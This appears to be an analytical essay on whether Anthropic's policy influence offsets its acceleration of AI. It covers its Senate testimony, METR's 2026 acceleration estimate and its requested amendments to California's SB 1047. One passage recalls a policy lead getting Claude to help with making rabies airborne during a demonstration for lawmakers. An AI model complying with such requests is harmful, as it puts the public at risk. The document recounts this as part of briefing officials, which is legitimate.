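# Anthropic's policy advocacy as an offset to its capability contributions

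## The argument that building frontier AI buys policy influence, 2021–2023

### A company that builds what it warns about

Anthropic, an American AI company best known for its Claude models, is a frontier developer. It trains frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Its leaders think such models could help people make biological weapons or could escape human control, and its chief executive has told Congress so under oath. Anthropic's capability contributions are what it adds to the pace of AI, either by making its own models more capable or by pushing rivals to hurry. If its leaders are right about the danger, the size of these contributions matters a good deal.

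One defence of Anthropic is that lawmakers listen to leading AI developers, so the company can win stronger safety laws than would otherwise pass. On this view, those laws do more good than the company does harm by speeding up AI development. The argument is hard to check. Anthropic never set it out in one place in its first three years, so readers have to piece it together from an essay, a comment thread and a Senate hearing.

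Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, two forerunners of ChatGPT. In a public interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he explained why they left. In 2019 and 2020, he and some colleagues were measuring what researchers now call scaling laws, which describe how AI models get better at all kinds of cognitive tasks with more data and computing power, even when the training method is fairly simple. The models they measured cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and they forecast that the trend would hold at $100 million and at $10 billion, with large consequences for the economy. Amodei said OpenAI's leaders broadly accepted the forecast, but his group doubted that they took seriously the care such a technology needed. The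 group left at the end of 2020.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which can make profits and take investors' money, but its charter also names a public purpose. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted that purpose from the 2021 certificate of incorporation: to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's improvement. Building advanced AI was therefore the stated aim from the start, and the stated purpose does not mention law or government.

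Anthropic has explained in several ways over the years why people with these fears would build the technology at all. Its explanations reduce to three claims, which its defenders often conflate, though evidence for one is not evidence for another.

Anthropic's early case for building frontier AI gave the most space to safety research. Its essay *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) gives safety research on frontier models as a major reason for the company to exist. Anthropic argued that the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique of training a model to follow a written set of principles. Researchers also need to see how methods change as models grow, the company argued, and if large models are very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce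 convincing evidence of it. It considered renting access to someone else's model insufficient because researchers need a model in-house to study its inner workings and retrain it.

The example claim, which Anthropic calls the Race to the Top, is that one careful company can lead its rivals to adopt safer practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest account of how this works. Amodei does not mean racing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes exert the same pressure. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, he cited the responsible scaling policy, under which Anthropic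 tightens its safeguards as its models reach set levels of danger. He said other companies did the same within a few months.

The policy claim is that a leading developer gets a say over law and regulation that it would not otherwise have. All three claims depend on the premise that powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, Askell and Carlsmith call the company's position a "calculated bet" that, if the technology is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

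Research, example and influence have different requirements, though. Research requires a large model and the freedom to study its internals, and a company can have both without releasing the model. Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. Setting an example requires more, because rivals copy a practice when it wins staff or customers, so the company that follows it has to be a serious competitor. Policy influence might require commercial success, expertise or just persistence. Nobody at Anthropic specified which in 2023, although the argument for building frontier AI to gain influence depends heavily on the answer.

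### What Anthropic said about policy

*Core Views* devotes very little space to policy. Anthropic sorted the future into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios by how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can make it safe, and Anthropic would collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous systems. In the optimistic scenario, it might help policymakers deal with the social upheaval from AI. It also hoped that its research on AI's effects would give policymakers useful tools. It did not explain how sounding the alarm would lead to legislation, or why governments would listen to Anthropic in particular.

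A reader asked about this gap in Anthropic's thread about the essay on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write. Jack Clark, who led the policy team, replied that the essay was already long and that he had not found an elegant way to fit policy in. He said the team briefed officials on how AI systems improve with scale and what that means for safety. It also pushed for a few specific things, including better safety measurement at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, and answered a growing number of questions after the launch of ChatGPT. When Clark demonstrated Claude to officials, he also showed them how to break its safeguards. He recalled that during a talk for the Congressional AI Caucus, he got Claude to play along when he asked how to make rabies airborne.

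Clark's reason for taking nearly every meeting is the closest thing to a stated theory of policy influence from Anthropic's early years. He expected that as the stakes rise, policymakers will give more weight to the labs that "showed up" for them before it was strategic to do so. This is plausible, but the influence he describes comes from turning up early and giving honest advice, including advice that doesn't benefit the company, and a university institute could do the same. Clark wrote about labs and may have assumed that officials would rather hear from people who build the systems, but he did not argue for this.

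Four months later, on 25 July 2023, Amodei testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, Amodei (2023) asked why anyone should build so risky a technology. He cited its benefits, from cancer treatment to cheaper energy, and the danger of ceding AI to adversaries. His last answer included the policy claim. He argued that the best protections against powerful AI often involve powerful AI, so a company at the frontier is well placed to develop them, and also "to see ahead and warn about risks, as I'm doing today".

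Amodei warned specifically about biological weapons. Over six months, Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had studied whether AI models could supply the hard steps in making one, which textbooks and search engines leave out. The models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models without proper safeguards would fill in all of them. He gave the findings only in outline and offered any interested senator a private briefing. He said that government officials who had already been briefed found the results disquieting.

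Amodei's requests were ambitious compared with what came later. He wanted the United States to secure the whole AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the trained models on companies' servers, and he wanted every new model to pass safety tests during development and again before release. The White House had announced voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, including Anthropic, the Friday before, and Amodei said that legislation could go further and make the tests compulsory. He also wanted funding for the science of testing, with NIST in charge. He accepted that strict standards might bring "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and said this might be necessary.

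Much of the later lobbying looks modest compared with that list or addresses different issues. Export controls, which limit foreign sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them, follow directly from the supply-chain request. A transparency law requires developers to publish their safety practices and report incidents, but it falls well short of the testing regime proposed in 2023 because no authority has to approve a model before release. Amodei's recommendations concerned only the federal government, so his written testimony did not cover preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same matter.

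Later statements add little to the policy claim. Amodei lists advocacy for "appropriate societal guardrails" as one of several things his company would do to reduce risk across the industry. Askell and Carlsmith mention only briefly that commercial success lets Anthropic study frontier models and have more impact on policy and industry norms. Hashim (2026), a critic, put the claim most bluntly in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writing that a big part of the company's stated theory for years had been that leading on AI earns "a seat at the table in Washington". That fairly summarizes what Anthropic has said, but it is firmer than anything the company put in writing in 2023. The strong form of the offset argument, that policy gains alone make up for the acceleration, comes more from the company's defenders and critics than from the company.

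### Weight, knowledge and money

"Influence" covers at least three different channels, and they depend on frontier models to different degrees.

One source of influence is that a company's support for a rule carries more weight when the rule would apply to it. Legislators often hear that a new rule will badly damage an industry, which is harder to believe when a company in that industry says it can comply. In the published record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, called the White House commitments unspecific and unenforceable. But he also reasoned that because Anthropic, OpenAI and others had promised security testing and transparency, these goals were achievable and would not stifle innovation. Professors and think tanks could not have given him that evidence, because they would not bear the cost of complying.

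The same fact can count against a firm. At the same hearing, Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said he had no interest in the companies' profitability and pointed out that the technology giants he distrusted had invested in those companies. A legislator who shares his view may treat a developer's support for a bill as a reason for suspicion.

Technical knowledge is a second channel of influence. Anthropic could tell senators what unreleased or unrestricted models do when biosecurity experts test them, and few people outside the industry could. It is less clear how much the senators needed this knowledge. Two of the best-known academics in the field, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, sat on the same panel, and neither ran a frontier developer. Blumenthal remarked that the testimony of all three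 witnesses reinforced the public's fears. The Senate would have heard the general warning without Anthropic, but it might not have heard the results of the biology study, or might have heard them later from somebody else.

The third channel is money, which pays for lobbyists, policy staff, grants to friendly organisations and election campaigns. Anthropic did not present money as a route to influence in *Core Views* or in the Senate testimony, but Askell and Carlsmith tie commercial success to policy impact, and commercial success brings in plenty of money. This channel depends most clearly on selling frontier models. It is also the least distinctive, because any rich company has it, including companies that want weaker rules.

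A lab can weaken one channel of policy influence by using another. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Anthropic Against Itself*, observed that a lab that wants people to trust its warnings as neutral loses some of that trust when it campaigns for controversial policies. And if its support for transparency rules is to count as an endorsement from industry, it cannot go much further than the rest of the industry in what it supports. A company may therefore have to choose between advocating the policies it thinks necessary and keeping its endorsement useful.

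Before *Core Views* appeared, outsiders had already noticed that influence was part of the plan. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* is a LessWrong post by someone who was considering a job on the company's operations team and had talked to its staff. A reply to the post mentions that Anthropic wants influence in AI governance, "where it helps to have a reputation/credibility as one of the major stakeholders". The reply also gives a financial reason for selling products, because training the best models costs far more than philanthropists will pay.

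### When influence would count as an offset

An offset is a benefit that someone claims makes up for a harm they have done. Amodei sets the right kind of test when he writes that Anthropic could reduce the risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". In a world without Anthropic, other people would still be writing bills and training models. Policy influence passes this test only if four things are true.

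1. The influence was real. Something in a law, an order or a vote came out differently because of what Anthropic did. Meetings and friendly quotations do not establish this.
2. It pushed towards safer policy. A developer can be very effective at getting a bill weakened, and that belongs on the harm side.
3. It was additional, meaning that the good effect would not have happened without Anthropic.
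4. It was large enough to match the harm done by the company's capability contributions, a calculation that needs an estimate of the acceleration first.

Additionality is the condition people most often skip, and carbon offsets show why it matters. Suppose a flight emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the airline pays a landowner not to fell a wood that holds the same amount. The payment offsets the flight only if the landowner would otherwise have felled the wood. If the landowner never planned to, the carbon would have stayed in the trees anyway, and the flight still adds 100 tonnes to the air.

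Policy offsets are harder to measure than forestry offsets because support usually changes a law's odds of passing rather than deciding the outcome. If Anthropic's backing raised a good bill's chance of passing from 60 to 70 percent, the company could claim a tenth of the bill's value, even if the bill passed and Anthropic was widely credited. It could claim nothing if the bill was going to pass anyway.

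The harm at issue comes from building frontier models, so only policy influence that also comes from building them can count as an offset. If Anthropic had stayed a research institute that tested other companies' models and briefed Congress on the results, any influence it would still have had can't justify building frontier models. Amodei makes a related concession that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. If policy influence works the same way, only the additional influence gained by leading can justify the extra speed that leading involves.

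### The first objections

Some people in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, thought this was a bad bargain even before Anthropic had a product. In *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, Rob Bensinger (2022) set out the views of Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group. Soares wanted Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and other labs to stop making AI more capable until researchers understood alignment better. He thought any company that declined to shorten the time left was helping, even if no others followed. Bensinger granted that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were unusually safety-conscious for AI labs, but argued that outperforming other labs on a few measures did not come close to outweighing the harm of "adding another capabilities org to the world".

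This challenges the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless, because Soares was concerned with how soon it comes. He weighed the lost time against alignment research and better conduct inside the labs, but he didn't consider policy. Someone who accepts his reasoning could still think that a good enough law would outweigh the lost time, provided it delayed powerful AI by more than the company had hastened it.

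The objections to *Core Views* in March 2023 were closer to the policy claim. One LessWrong commenter complained that Anthropic had promised to sound the alarm but had said little about how the alarm would work or whether it would, and had made no binding commitments. The commenter added that a world in which the alarm works is very close to one in which it comes too late. Others worried that Anthropic and OpenAI were already speeding each other up. Andy Matuschak, in his notes on the essay, found no discussion of incentives or of how the company would relate to governments. He wrote that its founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate, and that a promise to resist that pressure needed an extended defence. A commenter on *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* feared "safetywashing", in which good safety work makes a company that does harm overall look respectable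 and helps it recruit and raise money. The same concern applies in Washington, where a company can use a reputation for safety to promote whatever policies it likes.

Anthropic answered part of this. In *Core Views*, it conceded that safety-minded research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but replied that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying obsolete systems. It promised to commit publicly to building beyond certain levels of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to letting outsiders evaluate its models. The responsible scaling policy followed. In the thread, Anthropic's side said that the company leaned towards treating the whole range of scenarios as about equally likely, called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic one "absolutely terrifying", and said the first task in that case would be to recognise it. It said little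 about governments beyond Clark's comment. On incentives, the company could point to the first Claude, which by Amodei's account it delayed by about six months, just before ChatGPT came out, partly for fear of starting a race. Some critics in the thread gave the company credit for this costly choice, though it was a single decision by a small company with no product to protect.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) later offered another defence of the early years, writing that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about dangerous ones. If he is right, a little extra speed then did little harm, and a modest policy gain would offset it. Soares had already taken the opposite view, that researchers' understanding lagged far behind the systems they already had. The defence also has a problem with timing. If a company brings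 the whole sequence of models forward by three months, the dangerous models also arrive three months sooner, unless something slows the sequence again later. The three months are then lost from the period just before the dangerous models, which Amodei now wants to lengthen, rather than from 2023.

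## What Anthropic has added to the pace of AI, 2022–2026

### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic had the first Claude ready in spring 2022 but delayed it by six months because it feared a race. The race started anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023.

The delay probably gave the world less than six extra months. If Anthropic had launched Claude in the summer of 2022, rivals might have begun to hurry then, rather than after ChatGPT's launch a few months later. From December 2022 onwards, holding Claude back slowed only Anthropic. Defenders of the company can argue that one developer's restraint slows the industry only until another developer launches. Critics can answer that ChatGPT changed the pace of the whole industry, so one company's launch can matter a great deal.

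### What Anthropic promised about the frontier

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, whose largest version, Opus, beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on some tests. Some people who followed AI safety had believed Anthropic would stay behind its rivals, and they accused it of breaking its word.

The evidence for a promise comes mostly from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, said Amodei had given him the impression that Anthropic was committed to not meaningfully advancing the frontier with a launch. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had a long talk with Amodei in late October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, release only its second-best ones, and wait for somebody else to raise the standard before catching up. The first two public Claude models fitted that description, since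 Claude 2 was clearly weaker than GPT-4. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who worked at Anthropic, had also said the company wanted to avoid making things worse by advancing capabilities or feeding a race.

Another Anthropic employee remembered it differently. Before joining, he had tried to work out the company's strategy and never concluded that it had ruled out advancing the state of the art. He understood only that it would think carefully about when to release things. By 2024 the responsible scaling policy had replaced this loose intention. Under that policy, the decision to release a model does not depend on what rivals have released. When asked whether it had a policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art, Anthropic said no, and added that it thought Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out.

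No public document containing the promise has turned up, and Gwern's conversation took place before ChatGPT and almost a year before the scaling policy. Anthropic may well have meant to stay level with the frontier in 2022 and changed its mind once the race began. If so, it didn't tell the people who had relied on the earlier plan. It is unproven that Anthropic broke a commitment, but there is better support for the charge that it let investors and supporters keep a belief that was useful to it.

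Claude 3 itself may not have sped up AI progress much. Except on a test of graduate-level science questions, it scored only a little above the original GPT-4, then a year old, and below a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. Anthropic's defenders at the time took this to mean that the company was still behind, because OpenAI was presumably preparing something better.

### Anthropic's position in late 2026

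Nobody makes that defence now. In September, Karpf (2026) published *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a hostile reading of Amodei's proposals for slowing AI down. He wrote that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race" and beating OpenAI at its own game. He granted that Amodei's worry about the technology was sincere, but noted that it had not been enough to make Amodei delay taking Anthropic public.

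Anthropic's finances support Karpf's view of the company's position. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about thirteen times as much as a year before, including $17 billion in the third quarter. It had also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it due within twelve months. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had slipped back into an operating loss. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called a record, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June. Bhuiyan (2026) reported in *Anthropic closes first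 day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* that the company was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading.

Revenue affects the pace of AI because it pays for computing power. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold when he wrote in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. But some of Anthropic's customers would otherwise have paid OpenAI, and the revenue from them adds nothing to the industry's budget for chips.

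### What METR measured

The best outside evidence on Anthropic's speed is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quoted the same finding in another form, that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years before October 2025.

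Anthropic invited the evaluators in and gave them a good deal of data. They worked from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen employees. Their list of the data, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), included measurements from training runs, the computing power used in those runs, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. The evaluators did not try the unreleased models and, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), did not ask to.

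The public part of the estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Brinsa reports that scores on it rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When the evaluators changed their assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the ratio fell to 1.4 when the evaluators included other companies' models. The team did not all agree on "twice" and said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

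METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80 percent of it by October 2026. Other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was perhaps the biggest factor.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI help it would take to double the pace of capability growth. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In her model, growth comes from more training compute and better methods. If each used to supply half the growth and compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Her own range is two to three times. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output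 rises with the square root of labour, so two to three times the output needs four to nine times the labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the higher speed, so her final estimate is roughly ten times the labour, with wide uncertainty. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times, which the evaluators treated as very loose evidence.

If Cotra is roughly right, no amount of hiring could have had the same effect, and owning the strongest model is now a research advantage in itself. Amodei's argument that speed mattered little in 2023 would then not apply to 2026. At twice the old rate of progress, releasing a model three months earlier brings forward as much progress as used to take six months.

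Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of the scaling policy, conceded that the cuts made the work harder to verify, but defended them for the same reason and because the material was commercially sensitive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned summary, lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing items. It adds that, midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. That is awkward because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed compute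 allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, and had included a snapshot of the company's own allocation.

The company had also disclosed less publicly than privately. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

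METR compared Anthropic with its own past rather than comparing the world with and without Anthropic, which is the more important limit for the offset argument. Amodei says AI has begun to help build its successors across the industry. If rivals are getting similar help from their own models, much of the speed-up would have happened without Anthropic. It is also unclear from the benchmarks how far the gains extend to messy work that can't be graded automatically.

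### Two kinds of acceleration

Anthropic speeds up AI directly through its own methods and models. It also does so indirectly, by pushing rivals to move faster and by attracting money that would otherwise have gone outside the field.

How much a better method speeds up the field depends on who has it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, but a method or internal tool that Anthropic keeps private speeds up only Anthropic. Other companies benefit when staff change jobs, when Anthropic publishes, or when competitors work out from a product how it was made. The redactions that frustrate METR's readers may therefore limit the harm. They would not help if Anthropic itself were the first to build dangerous models, since those models would then arrive on its schedule whether or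 not anyone copied its methods.

Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump in the spring of 2026, with the model Mythos, in an otherwise unchanged trend. The steady acceleration appears when the graph includes unreleased models. Since rivals can react only to progress they know about, some of Anthropic's recent progress may not yet have put much pressure on them.

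Anthropic's effect on investment in AI could in principle run either way. *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a defence of the Claude 3 release, argued from an investor's point of view that if OpenAI alone had the best version of a world-changing technology, it could charge what it liked in an enormous market. With several comparable products, nobody knows which company will win, and the companies split the money. On this reasoning, a strong second company might make the field less attractive to fund. This was a fair point in 2024, but it is harder to believe after a year in which investors gave one of those competitors a record sum. The same investors might still have given OpenAI more if it had had no equal.

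None of this shows how many months Anthropic has sped up AI, because no one can observe when other companies would have reached the same abilities without it. Suppose Anthropic reaches some level of ability in January and OpenAI reaches it in May. The four-month lead is visible, at least to people inside the companies. But without Anthropic as a competitor, OpenAI might have taken until August, in which case Anthropic sped the field up by seven months. Or OpenAI might have kept Anthropic's founders, hired many of the same researchers, bought the same chips and got there in February, in which case Anthropic sped the field up by one month.

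### Whether others would have built it anyway

The usual defence is that somebody else would have done the same work. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November Amodei argued more broadly that when a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously.

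Part of this argument is convincing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT without competitive pressure from a public Claude, and Anthropic's founders had been building frontier models at OpenAI before they left. But the companies best placed to take over Anthropic's customers and staff were American, so the argument about authoritarian powers does little to explain why the United States needed one more frontier developer. Soares's concern about timing also applies here. Others would probably have built the same models eventually, but that could mean a week later or a year later. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information would help other developers go faster, which suggests that they don't yet have it and that the gap is of some size.

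Amodei no longer claims that Anthropic has added nothing to the pace of AI. He wrote in November that leading makes the Race to the Top work better, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He called this a real tension and said the company had surely made many mistakes in handling it, but judged that its record vindicated the strategy overall. His concession contradicts the strongest version of the replacement argument, because Anthropic's lead could not accelerate anything if rivals would have filled its place at once and in full. Amodei added that Anthropic had several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. That is a reason to think it has accelerated AI less than it could have, but he did not estimate how much speed it has added.

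## California's SB 1047, 2024

Anthropic had no clear lead over its rivals when it first tried to shape a major law. In February 2024, a month before Claude 3 came out, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in California. The bill would have legally required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. Anthropic asked for extensive changes in July and got many of them. In August it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was probably worth having. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

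### The bill as introduced

The original text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and any other model likely to do about as well on common benchmarks as one trained on that scale in 2024. Because training methods keep improving, the benchmark test would have covered cheaper and cheaper models. Wiener later narrowed the definition, and by July, according to the law firm Orrick (2024), a covered model had to exceed 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

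Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", meaning that the model would make certain disasters much easier to cause. The bill listed mass-casualty attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks doing at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure; equally costly damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person; and other threats of similar severity. A developer that could rule out all of these certified this under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties.

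Everyone else had to protect the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write what the bill called a safety and security protocol. This plan had to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm and name the tests and results that would show a model was safe, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer had to test the model again after training, and could not train or release it while an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained. A senior officer had to certify compliance every year, and the company had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

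The shutdown duty was contentious. The original definition covered every copy and modified version of a model held by "a person", which could be read to include people other than the developer. The final text limited the duty to models that the developer controls. Two days before the veto, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) still listed the scope of this "kill switch" among several provisions that opponents had misrepresented.

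The attorney general had to sue if he had reasonable cause to think a developer was breaking the law, even if nobody had been hurt. A court could then fine the company up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and up to 30 percent for later violations. It could also order the company to delete a model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

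A new office, the Frontier Model Division, would review the certificates, write safety standards and accredit outside bodies to check that companies met them. It would also draft jury instructions for lawsuits over injuries from dangerous models, and jurors would consider how rigorous the developer's protocol had been. Anthropic later based its whole alternative on that idea, a minor provision in Wiener's text.

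The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, according to the California Assembly's June 2024 analysis. An Assembly committee then proposed ending the exemption for models that their developers judged safe, putting the Division under a Board of Frontier Models, and requiring outside audits from 2028. So Anthropic was responding to a bill that Wiener and his colleagues had already rewritten in several places.

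### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's position was "support if amended", a formal stance in California's legislature meaning that the writer will back a bill only if lawmakers make specified changes. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill as written but thought its aims worthy. It did not believe that private companies had enough incentive to manage catastrophic risks on their own. It promised to support the bill if the committee adopted all its changes, but said it "may or may not" do so if the committee adopted only some.

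Anthropic objected mainly to enforcement before harm had occurred. It argued that AI safety was too young a field for any state to know which precautions worked, and cited its own experience. Senior staff, including Amodei, had spent months drafting its responsible scaling policy, yet applying it to a product launch for the first time still exposed many ambiguities. That policy was the oldest of its kind and less than a year old. Anthropic warned that a state agency writing standards this early could easily get them wrong, leaving companies to put effort into compliance that prevented no harm.

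A year earlier, Amodei had asked the Senate for mandatory safety tests on every new model before release. Anthropic now cited that testimony as evidence of the danger, but it no longer wanted the government to decide in advance whether a company's tests were good enough.

Anthropic proposed replacing standards with what it called deterrence. Any company training a model that cost more than $100 million would have to publish a safety plan, but could decide what the plan contained. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or follow its plan, made false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a defect in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, a court would be more likely to hold the company liable, even if someone else had misused the model.

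Anthropic defended that last step by arguing that when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts rightly don't hold the manufacturer liable, because it can't prevent the attack. But developers can train an AI model to refuse, so Anthropic said they have a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them. This was a lot for a developer to accept, because liability for what strangers do with a model could cost far more than a fine for a badly written plan.

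Anthropic saw no need for the Frontier Model Division if it had no standards to write or enforce. It called the Division's mandate broad and vague, said the staff would have no first-hand experience of building frontier models, and worried that a Division with a political agenda might hurt start-ups and independent developers as well as large labs. Anthropic proposed that the existing Government Operations Agency take over only the job of raising the size threshold as people learned more about which models were risky, which would let the agency narrow the law's reach but not extend it.

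Anthropic also wanted to delete two sections that it thought had little to do with catastrophes. One made AI companies and cloud providers publish uniform prices. The other made cloud providers check the identity of customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model, which Anthropic said federal rules already required.

Most of the remaining requests would have eased the burden on developers. Anthropic wanted them to have 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours. It asked for the bill's mention of perjury to be removed. It also wanted courts to be able to order a company to lock away a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model), but not to delete them. Whistleblower protection would cover only a developer's own employees, and only when they reported false statements or breaches of the plan. A company that adapted somebody else's model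 would take on duties only after spending $10 million or a tenth of the original cost, whichever was more. Anthropic also asked for an exemption for authorised military and intelligence work, and for the removal of the catch-all category of harm.

Some of these requests make sense on safety grounds. A team dealing with a dangerous incident may need the first three days to handle it rather than report it to the state, and Anthropic had found a clause that might have prevented outsiders from testing a model until it had already been tested. The whistleblower request is harder to defend. A safety law should protect an employee who thinks a model is dangerous even though the company has fully followed its plan, and Anthropic's wording would have left that employee with whatever protection existing labour law gave.

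### What the legislature adopted

The Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. Calvin described the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill. Anthropic considered the amended bill halfway between its own version and the original.

| Issue | As introduced, February | Anthropic's request, July | After the August amendments | Adopted? |
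|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines before harm | For any violation | Only for failing to publish or follow a plan, lying about it, or imminent catastrophic risk | Only if a violation causes harm or imminent risk | Yes, and more |
| Court orders before harm | Only for an imminent threat to public safety | Same short list as for fines | Available under ordinary California law | No |
| Standard for the safety plan | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Contents left to the company; quality counts after a catastrophe | "Reasonable care", judged partly by the plan's quality | Partly |
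| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | No new body | Division gone; an existing agency takes its main duties, under a larger board | Partly |
| Publishing the plan | Copy to the Division | Redacted version for the public | Redacted version for the public, full text for the attorney general | Yes |
| Perjury | Applies to certificates | Remove | Removed | Yes |
| Deleting model weights | A named remedy | Lock the weights away instead | No longer a named remedy | Mostly |
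| Uniform prices | Required | Delete | Deleted | Yes |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Required | Delete | Kept | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Unchanged | No |
| Whistleblowers | Protects reports of breaches of the law | Narrow, and leave out contractors | Lighter duties for contractors, otherwise kept | Slightly |

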